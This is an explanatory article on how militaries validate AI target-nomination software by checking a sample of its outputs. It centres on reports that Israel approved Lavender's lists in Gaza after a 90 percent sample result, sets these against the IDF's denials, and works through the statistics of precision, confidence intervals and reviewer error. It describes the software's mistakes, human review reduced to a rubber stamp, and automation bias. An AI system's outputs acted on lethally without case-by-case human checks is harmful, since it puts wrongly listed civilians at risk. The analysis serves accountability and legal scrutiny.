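# Checking a sample of AI-nominated targets instead of verifying each one

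## What is a sample check of a targeting system, and what does it replace?

In a sample check of a targeting system, analysts manually examine the evidence on some of the targets that military software has proposed, and use the results to estimate how often the software is right. The estimate can help an army decide whether to use the software. Commanders can also treat a good result as a reason to attack later targets whose evidence nobody has examined. The sample check then replaces case-by-case verification, in which someone examines the evidence on each proposed target before the attack. The law of armed conflict requires case-by-case verification so far as it is feasible.

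Software that proposes targets is a type of decision-support system, a program that proposes or ranks options while a person formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such programs back to the 1970s, when engineers wrote the rules by hand. Machine-learning systems instead extract patterns from large amounts of data. Many decision-support systems only translate intercepted speech, merge satellite and radar data, or draft briefings. Wood and colleagues treat target nomination separately because officers who use it can delegate the decision about who might die as well as the work of reading information. The nominated targets may be places or people. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli tool that lists buildings to attack and another that rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with armed groups.

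### From data to attack

Before any software runs, people decide which class of persons or objects an army may attack, such as the active members of a named armed group. The legal scholar Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this step legal qualification and finds little sign that states intend to hand it to software. The software then sorts individuals into or out of that class.

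Sorting requires data on a great many people and features to look for in the data. Occasionally the feature itself makes a person a lawful target, as when a sensor detects someone carrying munitions for the group. Otherwise the software has to rely on proxies, which are characteristics that tend to go together with membership. A uniform is an excellent proxy in a conventional war because hardly anyone but soldiers wears one. The proxies for fighters without uniforms are weaker. A 2021 book on military AI mentions sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and moving house often. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) identified the book's author as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200.

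Any one of these features is very weak evidence of membership. Wolf uses an invented example to show how they become stronger evidence in combination. Of the people who show all ten features in the example, 90 percent might belong to the group. Of those who show nine, 80 or 75 percent might belong, depending on which one is missing, and of those who show eight, 70 percent. A feature can also count against membership. If the group has almost no women, being female might lower the figure to 0.1 percent. A machine-learning system doesn't need anyone to set these weights. Developers give it records of people they already regard as members, and it finds what those records have in common and rates everyone else by how closely they resemble those members.

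The rating is a number, from 1 to 100 in the system reported from Gaza. Wolf interprets it as the probability that a person is a militant, but Fortune (2024) describes a score based on how many characteristics a person matched. Someone who matches 90 of 100 suspicious characteristics does not necessarily have a 90 percent chance of being a militant. Checking a sample of the people rated around 90 by other means is a legitimate way to estimate what share of them are militants.

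Officers then choose a threshold rating, and the system puts everyone rated above it on a list of nominations. A reviewer approves or rejects the nominations, and the work behind an approval varies greatly. The reviewer may recheck some of the data the system used and ask whether the nomination looks right, or may bring in a fact the system did not use. In either case, according to Wolf, the reviewer's job is to catch the wrong nominations, and success depends on factors such as available time, training and fatigue.

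A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform can see at once that he is an enemy and where he is. A nomination from a database is only a name, so someone, often with more software, must work out where the person is and whether the person at that place is the one on the list. Mistakes at this stage can lead to an attack on the wrong target even when the nomination was correct. Wolf recalls the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in the Kosovo war because it had mistaken the building for a different one. Checking whether a sample of the people on the list belong to the armed group doesn't measure how often an attack would find those people at the location identified.

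### What the numbers measure

"Accuracy" can refer to several different numbers, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a system rates 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. At the threshold the officers have chosen, it nominates 18,000 of the members and 1,940 other people.

| | Members of the group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 18,000 | 1,940 | 19,940 |
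| Not nominated | 12,000 | 968,060 | 980,060 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of true targets in the population that the system rates: 30,000 of 1,000,000, or 3 percent.
- Precision is the share of nominations that are correct: 18,000 of 19,940, or 90.3 percent.
- The error share is the rest of the nominations: 1,940 of 19,940, or 9.7 percent.
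- Recall is the share of all members whom the system nominates: 18,000 of 30,000, or 60 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of all non-members whom the system wrongly nominates: 1,940 of 970,000, or 0.2 percent.

Analysts who check only a sample of the system's nominations can estimate precision and the error share, but not how many members the system missed. ACEDS, an association for people who handle electronic evidence in lawsuits, gives a real count from legal document review, where software picks the relevant papers out of a large collection. An attorney and the software both marked 92 documents as relevant. The software alone marked 39 more, the attorney alone marked 31, and both passed over 221. If the attorney's judgments are treated as the correct answers, or ground truth, the software's precision is 70 percent (92 of the 131 documents it marked) and its recall is 75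 percent (92 of the 123 the attorney marked). The attorney could measure recall only by reading documents that the software had passed over, and analysts who review only nominations have no equivalent data.

Changing the threshold changes all of these except the base rate. In the invented case, if the officers lower it, the system might nominate 24,000 members and 9,700 other people. Recall would rise from 60 to 80 percent, which a commander looking for targets wants, but precision would fall to 71.2 percent. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes the same tradeoff in facial recognition, where requiring higher confidence produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. The right setting can't be chosen on technical grounds alone, because somebody has to decide how many wrongly listed civilians to risk for each additional fighter found.

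Writers on this subject often say "false positive rate" when they mean the error share. Wolf uses the term in both senses in a single article. He first gives it the standard meaning, the rate at which non-targets end up among the targets. Later he imagines a set of features such that 99 percent of the people who show them all are targets, and he gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100, which is the error share. He also supposes that only half of all targets show the full set. In the invented population, the list would then include 15,000 members and about 150 non-members, and the false positive rate would be roughly 1 in 6,400.

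The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a post by Andersin, repeats a reported "error rate" of ten percent without saying what it is a percentage of. It infers that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified, which works if the figure is a share of the nominations.

Both measures have the same numerator, the 1,940 people whom the system wrongly nominated, but the error share in the table is nearly fifty times the false positive rate because there are far more non-members than nominations. A commander who mistakes a false positive rate of 0.2 percent for the error share will expect about 40 wrong names on a list of 19,940, when there are 1,940. The opposite mistake, taking an error share of about 10 percent for the false positive rate, greatly overstates the number of errors. A system with a false positive rate of 10 percent would wrongly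 nominate 97,000 of the 970,000 non-members, and if it found the same 18,000 members, fewer than one nomination in six would be correct. Lowering the threshold, as in the example above, raises the false positive rate from 0.2 to 1 percent and the error share from 9.7 to 28.8 percent.

### Accepting a tool and accepting its outputs

An army that measures a precision of about 90 percent on a sample can use the figure to justify either of two decisions. The first is to accept the tool, which means giving its list to analysts as a starting point. The figure is good evidence for this decision. In a population where 3 percent of people are members, analysts would find a member about 3 times in 100 by picking names at random, and about 90 times in 100 by working from the list. They would also have a chance to find the list's mistakes before anyone attacks.

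Or it can accept the outputs, treating each later nomination as good enough to act on without further checks. The same figure then replaces the analysts' review as well as justifying their use of the tool. Wolf calls the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer catches the detection rate. If reviewers in the invented case examined every name and caught 80 percent of the mistakes, 388 of the 1,940 non-members would remain on the list. Without any review, all 1,940 would remain. The sample check removes very few of them. Analysts would expect to find about 29 wrong names among 300 nominations and could strike those off, but about 1,900 other non-members would stay on the list, and nobody would know which names were wrong.

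Case-by-case review takes time, and reviewers also reject some true members. If each review took an hour, the sample would take 300 hours and the full list 19,940. Militaries favour sample checks because lists of nominations grow faster than the staff who can examine them. In Israel, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the list grew from a few dozen senior commanders to tens of thousands of people, and the 2021 book describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them.

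An army can slide from accepting the tool to accepting its outputs without changing its formal procedure. A person still receives the list and approves the names, but now first confirms only that each name came from the approved system, instead of building a case against each individual. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, gives reason to expect this. It warns that pressure for speed could lead officers to delegate decisions to systems even when they know the systems introduce errors, and that the average officer may lack the training to understand the technical risks. A reviewer in that position has a strong reason to stop checking when headquarters gives a figure of 90 percent.

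The best-documented allegation that a sample check replaced verification of each target concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza. Sources told +972 Magazine that officers used it as an auxiliary tool until a sample check came out well, and that the army then approved its lists for general use. The Israeli military rejects this account, saying that it accepted Lavender only as a tool and that an analyst must independently examine each target. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

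## What was reported about Lavender in Gaza, and what is disputed?

The allegation about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner site, Local Call, published their accounts on 3 April 2024. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, kept the officers anonymous and refers to several by a letter. Much of the detail about how officers approved names comes from B., whom he describes as a senior officer who used the system.

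### From a few dozen targets to tens of thousands

The officers said that in earlier wars the army marked a person as a "human target" only if he was a senior commander, because bombing a man at home often meant killing his whole family. An officer first had to "incriminate" him by cross-checking the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. The list held only a few dozen names, so intelligence staff could do this for each one.

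After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. B. said officers often did not know who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. Lavender could produce as many names as the new policy required. It drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. For roughly the first two weeks, officers used its lists only as an aid.

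Commanders wanted more targets quickly. "They really shouted at us," B. told +972 Magazine. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an article that accuses Israel of genocide, cites a similar story from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. In that story, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet about two days into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had too few approved targets. By 10 November the army said that it had attacked 15,000. That figure does not show how many of the targets were people nominated by Lavender. Together with Halevi's reply, though, it suggests that the army ran short of approved targets in the first days and had overcome the shortage a month later, and this evidence does not rely on the six officers.

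### The sample and the approval

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had nominated. They concluded that the system had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers were to treat a nomination much like an order, and did not have to ask why the system had chosen the person or look at the raw intelligence.

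The one remaining check of the person was for officers to confirm that the target was a man, which B. said they could tell from the voice. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the other armed group that Lavender covered, have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, went through dozens a day, and described his own contribution as "a stamp of approval". Before a strike, somebody still had to consider how many civilians it might kill. The check on sex could not catch a man whom Lavender had listed wrongly, such as a relative to whom a militant had passed his phone.

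B. also said that officers had checked more at first, to make sure that the machine "didn't get confused", and had stopped once they saw that it was usually right. By his account, both the sample and their own experience with the system persuaded them.

At its peak, B. said, Lavender listed 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have confirmed the sex of all of them in about 206 hours. The length of the list depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran out of targets. The peak figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of those people the army attacked or how many were on the list when analysts took their sample.

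These details are not equally well supported. Four of the six officers mentioned about 37,000 names, but only B. mentioned the 20 seconds. +972 Magazine attributes the sample and the approval to "the sources", without saying how many described these or whether any took part in the check.

The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. E. said that the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save munitions. If that is right, most of those strikes came before the approval or soon after it, and the sample check explains few of them. Another officer said that in the first two weeks officers put several thousand people into the systems that tracked when a target was at home, and did not add everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, as ground troops entered Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of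 an AI genocide*, a podcast interview recorded about two years into the war, Abraham said that for many months the male check was the only supervision apart from the estimate of civilian deaths. His April 2024 article reports that the army had by then stopped mass-producing junior targets for attack at home, which would limit that use of the lists to less than six months.

### How the officers judged it

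Some of the officers defended the approval. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. He explained that because of the scale, the protocol was to rely on the machine being right often enough, even when an officer did not know whether it was right about a particular man. B. said the system had "proven itself". He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and everyone in the unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October. A third officer thought that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time in a war, and he accepted the resulting errors.

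The sources told +972 Magazine that the army knew Lavender marked some people wrongly and that its minimal supervision would not discover these errors. They said the system's typical mistakes included marking police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

Other officers had different objections. One said that the category of Hamas operative was too vague for a machine to apply. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender was troubled that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He argued that a system trained on their communications would pick out more civilians when the army applied it to everyone in Gaza. An officer who called the junior men "garbage targets"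 was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier, although he found this more ethical than flattening evacuated high-rises as a deterrent. By the time of the interview, B. also had doubts, and he expected the bereaved families to supply Hamas with recruits ten years later.

The sources' disagreement about whether the procedure was sensible makes what they describe somewhat more credible. Officers who thought it sensible had no obvious reason to invent it, and B., who defended the statistical approach, was describing his own conduct. But the six sources who agree on the basic account are anonymous, and one reporter chose and interviewed them all.

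### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account in a statement to +972 Magazine. It denied using AI to incriminate targets and denied that a kill list of the kind described exists. It said its tools are "auxiliary" and assist officers, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under IDF directives and international law.

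The IDF told the Guardian, with which +972 had shared the accounts, that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

On 18 June 2024 the IDF published a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024). It says that a trained analyst identifies each target under a standard operating procedure that binds all intelligence officers, and that an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing that strike's expected military advantage against its expected civilian harm. Analysts may not treat a person's presence in Lavender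 as sufficient grounds for identifying him as a target. The IDF adds that its tools cannot be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are".

Under that rule, no result from a sample check could have justified what the officers describe. But the IDF last updated the page in October 2026, so some of its current wording may be newer than June 2024.

The two accounts conflict less directly than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require analysts to examine each target while some of them spend only 20 seconds on it. The June 2024 statement also denies that Lavender selects targets "autonomously", but the officers had not quite alleged that. They said a person approved every name, so the question is whether that person examined any evidence. The accounts may overlap even on the claim that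 there was no kill list, since a database whose entries nobody had confirmed could still have been used as a list of people to attack.

If about a tenth of Lavender's nominations were wrong and analysts examined each one, they should have rejected a substantial number of men, and the IDF would have a record of it. The rejection rate and the average time spent per target would help settle the matter, but the IDF's statements include neither. They also include no reference to a sample check or a figure of 90 percent. Opinio Juris observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

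A 2023 lecture by an army colonel is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it uses no AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The colonel, who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, spoke at Tel Aviv University, and +972 obtained footage and slides. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and said the army had first used it in the Gaza operation of May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender in the passages that +972 quotes. He supported the IDF's account of who makes the decisions, stressing that "people of flesh and blood" do.

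### What later reporting adds

Several outlets have repeated the 90 percent figure without citing a new witness. Ynet, an Israeli news site, repeated the Guardian's account that an intelligence unit randomly sampled Lavender's predictions and concluded that they were 90 percent accurate, which led the IDF to approve extensive use of the system. Fortune noted that +972 gave the Guardian its material, so the +972 and Guardian reports count as one source for the figure.

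The New York Times published a much larger investigation in December 2024. Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select and vet targets, according to Country News. They found that immediately after 7 October the military had allowed mid-ranking officers to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. This meant officers could attack rank-and-file militants at home, according to GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed and said its forces had followed the law.

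This strongly supports two parts of the officers' story: the widening of the target list to junior members, and the number of civilians the army would accept killing with each of them, which two of the officers had put at 15 or 20. It is weak evidence about the sample check, because a rule about bystanders applies after an officer has decided that a man is a militant, and an army could combine a permissive rule with very careful identification. Abraham says in the podcast interview that the Times and the Washington Post have since verified much of his reporting, but the specific finding he cites from the Times is the allowance of 20 civilians.

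The Post's investigation, also from December 2024, contains testimony closer to the IDF's position. An Israeli intelligence official told the Post that the Gospel, the system that lists buildings, and other AI tools do not make decisions autonomously. In The Jerusalem Post's summary, an analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". The examples given are the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military objects, which an analyst can often check against a satellite image. They don't show whether officers vetted names as carefully. The military told the Post that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Ynet also quotes this claim, which comes with no measurement.

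Judging by this coverage, the officers who spoke to +972 are still the only source for the random sample, the 90 percent result and the claim that the check only confirmed a target was male.

In 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compared the number of militants recorded as dead in an internal army database with the Gaza Health Ministry's total of 53,000 deaths. The IDF confirmed that the database exists but called the published figures incorrect, according to Common Dreams. Even if the figures are right, they do not measure how well Lavender identified militants. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and five members of his household, 83 percent of the dead would be civilians even though the target list contained no mistakes. The figure also includes deaths from attacks that had nothing to do with Lavender.

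The most recent dispute concerns *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor and the Guardian produced. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film includes testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel, but that number is not directly comparable to the original six sources. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the witnesses speak about different subjects. One describes an AI system for identifying Hamas operatives, for example, and another describes soldiers burning homes. Since all the witnesses are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the original six are among them. The newspaper also faults the filmmakers for not asking the IDF to respond before release, whereas the April 2024 article included the military's denial.

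The IDF responded to the film on 1 October 2026. According to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*, it repeated that Lavender is a database to assist analysts and that AI has never independently selected targets. The IDF also argued that intelligence personnel know only the "limited, initial stages" of a process that later involves planners, legal advisers and commanders. The Guardian replied that the witnesses included people involved in operations and final authorisation, according to the Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion piece hostile to the film.

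The IDF's objection somewhat weakens the claims about how many civilians commanders were willing to kill. It weakens the claims about Lavender less, because identifying a person as a militant is one of those initial stages, and intelligence officers would know how it worked. The objection would matter more if officers at the later stages often reconsidered who the target was. The military does say that those stages sometimes led to demands for more intelligence.

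### What nobody has published

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. Israeli law also requires +972 to submit articles with new information on security matters to the military censor, who can delete passages, and the magazine is not allowed to reveal which ones. If a detail is missing from the April 2024 article, readers cannot know whether the officers didn't know it, Abraham left it out or the censor removed it.

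The missing details include most of what a statistician would ask about the sample check:

- Nobody has published the exact size of the sample. "Several hundred" could mean 200 people or 900, and no count of right and wrong nominations has appeared.
- The officers said that analysts sampled at random from people whom the system had selected, but not which list they used. It might have covered all of Gaza or one area, and it might have dated from the first days of the war or from the day of the check.
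- The threshold at the time is unknown, as are the lower ones that officers used on other days. Abraham has called the threshold arbitrary, but he has not given the number.
- The people who judged the nominations were "intelligence personnel". Whether they could see Lavender's rating as they worked, and whether they had any evidence beyond the data that had produced it, remains unclear.
- It is not certain what they counted as a correct answer. +972 describes the 90 percent in one passage as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and in another treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside its military wing. A police officer working for the Hamas government could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to the military wing.
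- No text of the approval is public, so its conditions are unknown, including whether it had an end date or applied only to a particular threshold.
- Nobody has said whether analysts repeated the check. +972 refers once to "internal checks" in the plural but gives a date and a result for only one. According to JNS, the IDF says that it has reviewed hundreds of incidents from the war, including cases of unintended civilian casualties. Reviews of that kind start from strikes that raised concern, so they could not replace a second random sample of Lavender's nominations.

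## What does 90 percent correct in a few hundred cases show?

The exact size of the Israeli sample is not known, so any calculation has to assume one. Suppose the analysts drew 300 names at random from Lavender's list and judged 270 of them correct. This matches the reported 90 percent, and 300 is a fair reading of "several hundred".

### The margin of error

A second random sample of 300 names from the same list would probably have produced a slightly different result, such as 264 or 277 correct. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they drew many samples and calculated a 95 percent interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share of correct names.

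The usual textbook interval is the measured share plus or minus a margin. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed that a 95 percent interval calculated this way often contains the true share less than 95 percent of the time, and that the shortfall varies erratically. With a sample of 100, the interval contains a true share of 10.6 percent about 95 times in 100, but a true share of 10.7 percent only 91 times. They recommend several alternatives, including one from a 1927 paper by Wilson, and found that these give very similar results for samples of more than 40.

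Wilson's interval uses the number correct (X), the sample size (n), the measured share (m, which is X divided by n) and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √[m(1 − m) + z²/(4n)]

With 270 correct out of 300, the interval is 0.895 ± 0.034, or about 86 to 93 percent. If the list of 37,000 names that Lavender produced at its peak was as accurate as the one the analysts sampled, it contained roughly 2,600 to 5,150 wrong names. The army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, so this range does not estimate how many people it killed by mistake.

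The width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many names the analysts checked, and hardly at all on the length of the list, so a sample of 300 can support a conclusion even though it is less than 1 percent of 37,000. If they checked 200 names and found 180 correct, the interval would run from 85 to 93 percent. If they checked 900 and found 810 correct, it would run from 88 to 92 percent. Not knowing the exact sample size therefore matters less than it might seem, and the small size of the check is a weak objection on its own.

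A sample of 30,000 names would narrow the interval further, to about a third of a percentage point on either side. It would not fix the figure's other problems, which concern how the reviewers decided that a name was correct and which names the average combines.

### When reviewers confirm wrong names

The interval treats every verdict by a reviewer as true. Suppose instead that the reviewers confirm every real member of the armed group, but also confirm some of the people whom the software has nominated by mistake. Let p be the true precision of the list and q the share of wrong names that the reviewers confirm. Members make up a share p of the sample, and the reviewers confirm all of them. Non-members make up the remaining 1 − p, and the reviewers confirm a fraction q of those. The measured share is the sum:

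m = p + (1 − p)q

If 240 of the 300 people are members and the reviewers wrongly confirm half of the other 60, they will mark 240 + 30 = 270 names as correct and report 90 percent precision when the true figure is 80 percent. Rearranging the equation gives the true precision for any measured one, p = (m − q) / (1 − q). The table applies this to a measured 90 percent.

| Share of wrong names that reviewers confirm | True precision | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
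|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3,700 |
| One quarter | 86.7% | about 4,900 |
| One half | 80% | 7,400 |
| Three quarters | 60% | 14,800 |
| Nine tenths | 0% | 37,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, in which reviewers approve nine in ten names from a list that contains no members. In a more plausible case, reviewers who confirm half of the wrong names still overstate the precision by 10 points, about three times the sampling margin of error.

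Reviewers can also wrongly reject real members. If s is the share of real members they confirm, the equation becomes m = ps + (1 − p)q. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a paper about using one language model to grade another's answers, calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Fiedler (2026) uses the same equation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* to show that the share of answers a judge approves is generally a biased estimate of the share that are right.

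Reviewers' mistakes can bias the measured precision in either direction. Suppose they confirm half of the non-members on the list but also reject 5 percent of the members. A measured 90 percent then corresponds to a true precision of about 89 percent. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel because members greatly outnumber non-members, so a low rate of wrong rejections can offset a high rate of wrong confirmations. Reviewers who were strict enough could have made Lavender look less accurate than it was.

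Anyone who knew s and q could correct the figure by solving the equation for p, which gives (m − q) / (s − q), known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The correction also magnifies the sampling error, because it divides by s − q. If s is 1 and q is one half, the interval of 86 to 93 percent for the measured share becomes 72 to 86 percent for the true share, or about 5,250 to 10,300 wrong names on a list of 37,000. This range assumes that q is known exactly. To estimate q, the army would have to give its reviewers people whom Lavender had nominated but who were certainly not members, and count how many the reviewers confirmed. Neither the officers nor the IDF's statements mention such a test.

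### Reviewers who read the same records

The value of q depends mainly on whether the reviewers had evidence that the software lacked. +972 Magazine does not report whether they did. The officer B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The software then attributed the phone's history to its new user. A reviewer who opened the file would see a militant's calls and contacts and probably agree with the software. To find the mistake, he would need evidence from outside the file, such as a recording of a different voice or a report that the phone had changed hands.

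The same applies to two men who share a name and a nickname. If the database has merged their records, the reviewer reads the merged file and finds what looks like good evidence against the wrong man. For mistakes of this type, q could be close to 1. It would be much lower where the records were sound but the software had drawn too strong a conclusion from them, because a person reading them might well see that the evidence was weak.

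Reviewers who rely on the same records will probably also reject few real members, because the records that led the software to nominate someone usually contain something that points to membership. Wrong rejections are therefore less likely to have cancelled out the wrong confirmations. Reviewers who know that the software nominated everyone in the sample may also lean towards agreeing with it. Wolf discusses this tendency as automation bias, in which people put too much confidence in a machine's proposals.

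On the other hand, the analysts rejected about a tenth of the sample, so they had some basis for disagreeing with the software. B. also knew that the software had often made mistakes because of phones, so somebody discovered at least some of those mistakes, although perhaps only after a strike. The reported facts fit a q of one quarter and a q of three quarters equally well.

A medical experiment shows how mistakes in an answer key can hide a user's mistakes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once unaided and once with help from a deliberately imperfect image classifier. The researchers first scored the students against labels from a public repository, the same source as the classifier's training labels. By that standard, the classifier's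 help raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent, a statistically significant gain.

They then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the same images. These readers worked separately, without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's predictions or the students' answers, and met afterwards to settle disagreements. They could classify only 27 of the 50 images clearly. On those 27, help from the classifier raised accuracy from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, but the gain was not significant in the main analysis.

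Two of the X-rays were healthy according to both the repository's labels and the classifier, but the panel found arthritis in them. The students agreed with the classifier 51 times on those two images, and all 51 decisions were correct by the repository's labels but wrong by the panel's grades. On three more images, the classifier and the panel found arthritis where the repository's labels indicated none, so 101 decisions to agree with the classifier went from wrong to right when the panel's grades replaced the labels.

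The study shows that the same decisions can support different conclusions under two answer keys, and the two X-rays are a small example of the problem with the phones. The study does not prove that a classifier usually shares the errors of its training labels. Baltay and colleagues found no such tendency in their 50 images, and their panel is also an imperfect standard, since its members often disagreed before they met. The panel's working conditions suggest that an independent check of nominations would need reviewers who use evidence from other sources and do not know which people the software nominated.

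### What counted as an operative

Even a reviewer with perfect information would need a definition of "correct". The reported 90 percent could refer either to affiliation with Hamas or to membership of its military wing. The first group is much larger because Hamas also governed Gaza.

The officer who found the category too vague for a machine asked whether it included someone who draws no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things", or a former member. Another officer, A., said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". A man who had left Hamas a year before the war would apparently have been a correct nomination under that rule, but he would have been a mistake under a rule that covered only current fighters.

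B. said that the definition of an operative changed over time. When the army defined the term more broadly, Lavender began to nominate police officers and civil defence personnel, who in his view helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. He attributed the change to "where you set the bar", which conflates the threshold with the definition. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known members less closely, while widening the definition makes some nominations correct that would previously have counted as errors. If the analysts took their definition from the bar that applied that day, a lower bar could have added police officers to the list without reducing the measured accuracy.

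A hypothetical split of the 300 names shows how much the question put to reviewers could matter. Suppose 235 of the men belong to the military wing, 35 are policemen, rescue workers, former members or occasional helpers, and 30 have no connection with Hamas. Reviewers who ask about affiliation will mark 270 correct, or 90 percent. Reviewers who ask about the military wing will mark 235 correct, or 78 percent. At those rates, the number of wrong names on a list of 37,000 rises from 3,700 to about 8,000, even though both groups of reviewers judged every man's role correctly.

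The analysts may well have used the narrower definition, since B.'s account implies that it applied at times. If they did, they already counted policemen and rescue workers as errors in reaching the 90 percent figure. The IDF's reply to the Guardian, quoted by Opinio Juris, describes the database as holding information on "military operatives". This also suggests a narrower category than affiliation, but the IDF does not specify whom the term includes.

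The complaint about Lavender's training data concerns the same definition. The source who raised it said that the data science team used "Hamas operative" loosely and so also included civil defence workers in the training data. A system that learns from such examples will nominate other rescue workers, as well as people with no link to Hamas who use their phones as rescue workers do.

A sample check could reveal only some of this. Careful reviewers might notice that a nominated man had no connection with Hamas and mark his nomination as wrong. But if they shared the team's loose definition, they would mark a rescue worker's nomination as correct. Their judgments would then contain the same mistake as the training data, so the measured accuracy would not reflect it. The check would reveal the mistake only if the reviewers used a written definition set by someone other than the developers.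 The source's objection therefore applies even if the 90 percent was counted correctly, and the army could not answer it by citing that figure.

The knee X-rays raised a similar difficulty. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as intermediate, neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic, and the researchers had to choose how to count them. When they counted these images as healthy, 247 of the students' 354 mistakes in following the classifier were false alarms. When they counted them as arthritic, all 533 such mistakes were missed disease, although the students' decisions were the same. On a target list, the intermediate cases are helpers and former members, and a yes-or-no verdict on each name doesn't show how the reviewers chose to count them.

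### Groups inside the average

Even with a clear definition and reliable reviewers, 90 percent is an average over everyone in the sample. Software that nominates people by rating will usually be less accurate near the threshold, where people show fewer of the features it looks for. Suppose 250 of the 300 names have high ratings, and 240 of those are correct (96 percent). The other 50 are just above the threshold, and 30 of those are correct (60 percent). Overall, 270 of the 300 are correct, or 90 percent.

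| | Names | Correct | Precision | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ratings | 250 | 240 | 96% | 93% to 98% |
| Near the threshold | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| Whole sample | 300 | 270 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

The names near the threshold make up one sixth of the sample and contain two thirds of the errors. An officer who relied on the overall figure would expect one in ten of these names to be wrong, but four in ten are. With only 50 such names in the sample, the interval is so wide that their true accuracy might be below one half. The overall 90 percent also depends on the mix of names. A list split equally between high-rated and near-threshold names would be 78 percent correct, even with the same accuracy in each group.

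Analysts who had recorded the rating of each name in the sample could have made this table in a few minutes, but nobody has said whether they did. Names can also be divided in other ways that are harder to examine. For example, men who had recently acquired a second-hand phone might make up a twentieth of the list. A sample of 300 would then include about 15 of them, and if 9 of the 15 were correct, the interval would run from 36 to 80 percent.

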